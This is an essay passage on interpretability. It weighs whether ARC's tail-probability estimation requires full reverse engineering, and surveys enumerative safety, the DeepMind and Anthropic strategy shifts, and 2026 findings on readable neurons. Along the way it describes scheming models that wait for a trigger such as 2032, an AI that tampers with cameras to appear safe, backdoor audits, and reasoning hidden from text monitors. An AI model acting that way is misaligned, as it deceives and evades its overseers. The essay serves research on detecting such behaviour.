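A scheming model waiting for a signal might have its own estimate of the signal's probability. Matolcsi says that extracting this estimate would be very useful, but that it is no different from extracting any other belief the model would rather hide, such as what color a ball is. ARC has worked for years on this older problem, which it calls "eliciting latent knowledge". Its standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and learns to make the diamond appear safe on camera, when the owner wants to know whether it is really there. Matolcsi thinks the necessary information is in the single run in which the model makes its plans, so carrying distributions through the network seems irrelevant.

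ARC agrees that estimating tail probabilities and eliciting latent knowledge are closely related problems, but hopes that progress on the first will help with the second. Even a skilled thief might fail to fool the cameras one time in a trillion. If an estimator could measure that probability of visible tampering, developers could train the AI to lower it without ever seeing a successful theft. This would work only if the AI could not lower that probability by getting better at hiding the tampering.

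Matolcsi's objection is strongest when the goal is a real forecast, because the network's response to a signal does not determine how likely that signal is to appear in the world. The objection is weaker when the goal is to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. A distribution that includes the signal is enough for that, even if the model assigns the signal a very low probability.

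## Would a complete estimator be reverse engineering under another name?

The last step of the argument equates modeling every pathway in a network with reverse engineering it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts much of this. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says it aims for "full, algorithmic understanding", whereas almost all other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that humans can follow. ARC thinks most networks are far too complex for a person to understand completely, so the explanation it gives an estimator as advice may be as large and unreadable as the network.

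This concedes that the explanation must be complete and denies only that a human must be able to follow it. Whether the last step holds then depends on what "reverse engineering" means. If it means recovering what a network's parts compute and how they combine, ARC is attempting it. Olah's comparison with compiled software suggests a stricter meaning, because people who reverse engineer a program usually want something like source code, which they can read and edit. ARC doesn't promise an explanation that people could read or edit.

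### Comparing the two tasks

ARC's broad goal lies between estimating the probability of a single event and the ambitious kind of interpretability.

| | Estimating one event | ARC's broad goal | Ambitious interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must cover | Whatever could noticeably change that event's probability | All the structure the network has learned | Every mechanism |
| Must people be able to read it? | No | No | Yes |
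| Questions it answers | One probability | Any typical question about average outputs | Any question, including why the network does something and how to change it |
| Test of success | Error for a given amount of compute | The same, averaged over many questions | None that researchers agree on |

Explaining a model's behavior could take much less work if people don't have to understand the explanation. In 2022 Christiano wrote in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation. He expected some other goals of interpretability to be even harder, such as locating the part of a model that searches for plans and giving it a different objective.

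The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a clearer test of success. *AlgZoo* attributes the lack of effort to fully understand small models partly to confusion over what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. It treats explaining a trained model as mechanistically estimating its loss, and anyone can compare that estimate with the measured loss. An estimate of a rare event's probability, however, can be checked this way only if the event is common enough to measure.

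ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". The ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi's criticism nevertheless argued that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful for something, for essentially the same reason that exhaustive mechanistic interpretability would be.

### When an estimator needs less

An estimator for one event can ignore anything that cannot affect that event. In Hilton's example, suppose that the model can behave harmfully only if the check for 2032 passes. The probability of harm is then at most the probability that the check passes. An analyst who can show that this probability is below 10⁻¹² does not need to know how the model would plan or carry out the harm, although a reverse engineer would have to explain both.

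An estimator can also ignore parts whose effects are small enough. Suppose a network produces a harmful output when a score is above zero, and an analyst has modeled the parts that contribute most of the score. Their total, S₀, follows a bell curve with mean −6 and standard deviation 1. If the analyst can prove that the rest of the network never moves the score by more than 0.1 in either direction, then the tail probability p satisfies

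P(S₀ > 0.1) ≤ p ≤ P(S₀ > −0.1).

The lower limit is about 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the upper limit is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ is within a factor of two of the true probability, whatever the unmodeled parts compute. Even the weak reading of the argument is false for such a network, because the estimator is guaranteed to be this accurate without modeling every mechanism.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the possible effect grows. If the unmodeled parts could move the score by 1 instead of 0.1, the upper limit would be more than 200,000 times the lower one. Tight limits are hard to prove for a language model. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that all later layers take as input. Almost every part therefore has some route to every output, and the connections alone rule out very few effects. A proof has to rely on the sizes of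 the effects, and worst-case limits tend to become very loose over many layers because they assume that all the small effects push in the same direction.

How much of a model an estimator can leave out also depends on how broad the event is. Estimating the probability that the model outputs a particular token might involve a small part of what the model has learned. An estimator for the event that the model recommends something catastrophic might need nearly everything the model has learned about how the world works, because the recommendation could involve chemistry, finance or persuasion.

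In the exchange with Matolcsi, the ARC researcher considered restricting the estimator to formally defined events over formally defined input distributions. The estimator would then have to explain only what bears on the event, which might let it avoid facts the model had memorized from its training data, though it was unclear whether even this narrower task would be free of them. The researcher did not find the restricted version especially compelling, partly because few useful applications would fit it.

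### When reverse engineering isn't enough

Conversely, fully reverse engineering a network doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of its output probabilities. Anyone can read the 3-CNF network and say what each unit does, but nobody has an efficient way to compute how often it outputs 1, and an estimator could still be wrong by any factor.

Christiano gives a less extreme example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. The rules might take 200 bits to write down, but the cells show statistical regularities that do not follow from them in any obvious way. Explaining one of these regularities might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. Someone can therefore know exactly what every part does and how it interacts with its neighbors, and still lack the fact needed for an accurate estimate.

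Christiano thinks a search could find such patterns. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a large correlation only if they often arise by chance, so a search that uses as much compute as the simulation should find them about as quickly as the simulation does. This reasoning is much less helpful for tail probabilities. If a pattern arises in one run out of a billion, such a search would need about a billion runs' worth of compute to find it, which is no better than sampling.

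### Obstacles that both projects face

Christiano's main example in 2022 was a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. The model might predict this because it represents a person standing there, or because it represents someone tampering with the camera. ARC wants an explanation specific enough to tell these cases apart. If one neuron represented a person's presence, finding that neuron would be the hard part, and it would be just as useful to an interpretability researcher. Christiano did not expect the representation to be so simple, but if many neurons encoded a person's presence in a complicated way, ARC and the interpretability researcher would both have to work out that encoding.

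He concluded that ARC's plan effectively requires progress in interpretability. He was tentatively optimistic that likely forms of mechanistic interpretability would be enough for the plan, and that any obstacle to the plan would probably obstruct interpretability too. He acknowledged that ARC's goal could be harder than interpretability in one respect, because an explanation that satisfies a researcher's intuition might not count as a valid argument in ARC's formal sense.

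The objection that tail estimation requires a complete account of the network also applies to any interpretability method that needs one. If Christiano is right, the objection therefore does not favor ordinary interpretability over ARC's approach.

Christiano also anticipated the objection that ARC was playing a "shell game" by moving the hard part of alignment into the search for explanations and then claiming progress on everything else. He replied that a formal definition of an explanation would turn the hard part into a well-posed search, with an objective that a computer can check, even if the search proved intractable. That improves on a goal nobody can state precisely, but it doesn't make the search any smaller.

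### Safety by listing every feature

Interpretability researchers make a similar demand for completeness. Olah has promoted enumerative safety, the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking that none is dangerous. A complete list might support a claim about all situations, whereas behavioral tests can cover only those that testers think of.

The list of features has to be nearly perfect. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, was fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety and thought it would have to meet something like a 99.9% standard. Even that might not be enough. If researchers had identified 99.9% of the features in a model with ten million, 10,000 would be left. If every feature were equally likely to be missed, a single dangerous one would have a one in a thousand chance of being among them. But unidentified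 features tend to be the rare ones, as the search for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested, so a feature that matters only in unusual situations is more likely than most to be missing.

The participants also disagreed about how much of a model an explanation needs to cover. One way to measure coverage is to replace part of a model with the explanation of what it does and see how much of the model's performance remains. By one participant's rough calculation, an explanation that preserved less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would give a model only about as good as GPT-3.5. An explanation that covered 90% might therefore describe only abilities that were never a safety concern. The participant suggested a standard of about 99%.

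Another participant thought that reaching 99% would be extremely difficult, because models probably contain many simple rules that interact in messy ways. They also doubted that it was necessary, since most of the important difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 might come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. This is a reasonable defense of using partial explanations to understand a model's abilities, but it is less reassuring about rare outputs. If a few places matter that much, an explanation could cover 99% of the performance and still leave out the place that causes a catastrophe.

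### The pragmatic and ambitious camps

Several prominent researchers have since given up on complete accounts, at least as a near-term goal. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, does not expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether superintelligent systems are safe. Interpretability methods make errors, there is no ground truth to compare their results with, and it is hard to prove that a model contains no deception. A sufficiently intelligent system could also get around behavioral tests. Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defense. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin summarized his view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

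In December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now choose problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks they can test today. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, has also shifted its focus, to catching misaligned reasoning inside the model and finding the causes of bad behavior that has already occurred. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that only read a model's text may miss more.

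Neither change of strategy shows that a complete account is impossible, and the teams changed partly because other work was urgent. But a tail estimator has no known incident to start from, so it can't be simplified the way an incident investigation can, by ignoring everything unconnected to the incident.

A few days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He describes the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work and argues that it is still viable, citing progress in finding circuits (connected groups of components that perform a task) that are simpler and more faithful to what the network does. One example is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which researchers forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few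 connections. They hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Sparse training could also make tail estimation easier, but only for networks trained this way.

A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questioned what full human understanding could mean, since models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could hold it all in mind. A weaker goal would be for a person to be able to answer any specific question about the model, given plenty of time. That is much closer to ARC's position, in which a large explanation is stored and consulted when a question comes up. If the ambitious side settles for this goal, the two sides differ mainly on whether a person or an algorithm consults the explanation.

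### Are single neurons understandable after all?

Findings in October and November 2026 made a complete account seem more attainable. They concern the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

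Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field, including himself, misread this evidence. He thinks most of the seemingly unrelated jobs grew out of a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each side a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts.

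In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another language model in more detail. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's role. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.

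Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron fires for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, which looks much less arbitrary once one knows that the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the facts were still readable.

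### What readable neurons would change

The biggest gain for enumerative safety is that nobody has to discover the neurons. Unlike the features a sparse autoencoder learns, a network's neurons form a complete list fixed by its architecture. This is a little like having the wiring diagram that made it possible to list every failure condition of the Polish electrical grid.

The list contains parts, but a pathway is usually a combination of parts. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that Cammarata does not yet understand would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. An explanation of the understood poles also has to cover everything that happens when they act together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of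 neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Those 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs that could interact on a single token.

A component's effect can depend on its strength and on what it is combined with. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a direction in a language model's activations that steered the model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found two directions that each steered the model toward one task when added alone, but toward an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt searched for these directions, and they may rarely or never occur in normal use. But they show that labeling each direction is not enough to predict what the model will do when a rare input produces an unusual strength or combination.

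The neurons are also only part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that MLP neurons probably do not store unrelated concepts together, but expects this kind of compression in the residual stream. If so, readable neurons could still pass information through a channel that is hard to read, and a complete account would have to include that channel.

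Most of the evidence about what neurons do also comes from ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions were most accurate for strong activations, which also mattered most to the model's average performance. A tail probability can depend on many weak activations adding up, or on something a neuron almost never does. Tigges and colleagues describe one neuron that normally responds to Colorado but occasionally responds to tornadoes. A description based on common examples could miss a rare pathway like this, even in a frequently used neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the prompts researchers use to study neurons matter because one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behavior before anyone had seen it.

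Some evidence suggests that descriptions can go beyond the samples. A model given only the descriptions could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. An estimator might use descriptions this way to find inputs that random sampling would miss. It would then need to work out how often such inputs occur, and whether the neuron has triggers that the description leaves out.

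Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata counts neurons whose main job he can name. By ARC's standard, understanding a model means being able to calculate its performance from its weights. ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, even after working out what several of its neurons do.

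Readable neurons may be more useful for finding dangerous pathways than for ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, including in models with planted backdoors. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining, much as Gaperon's triggers reuse its ordinary language circuits. An auditor who has the original model can therefore narrow the search to what changed, without explaining the rest of the network. The comparison is less useful for behaviors already present in the original.
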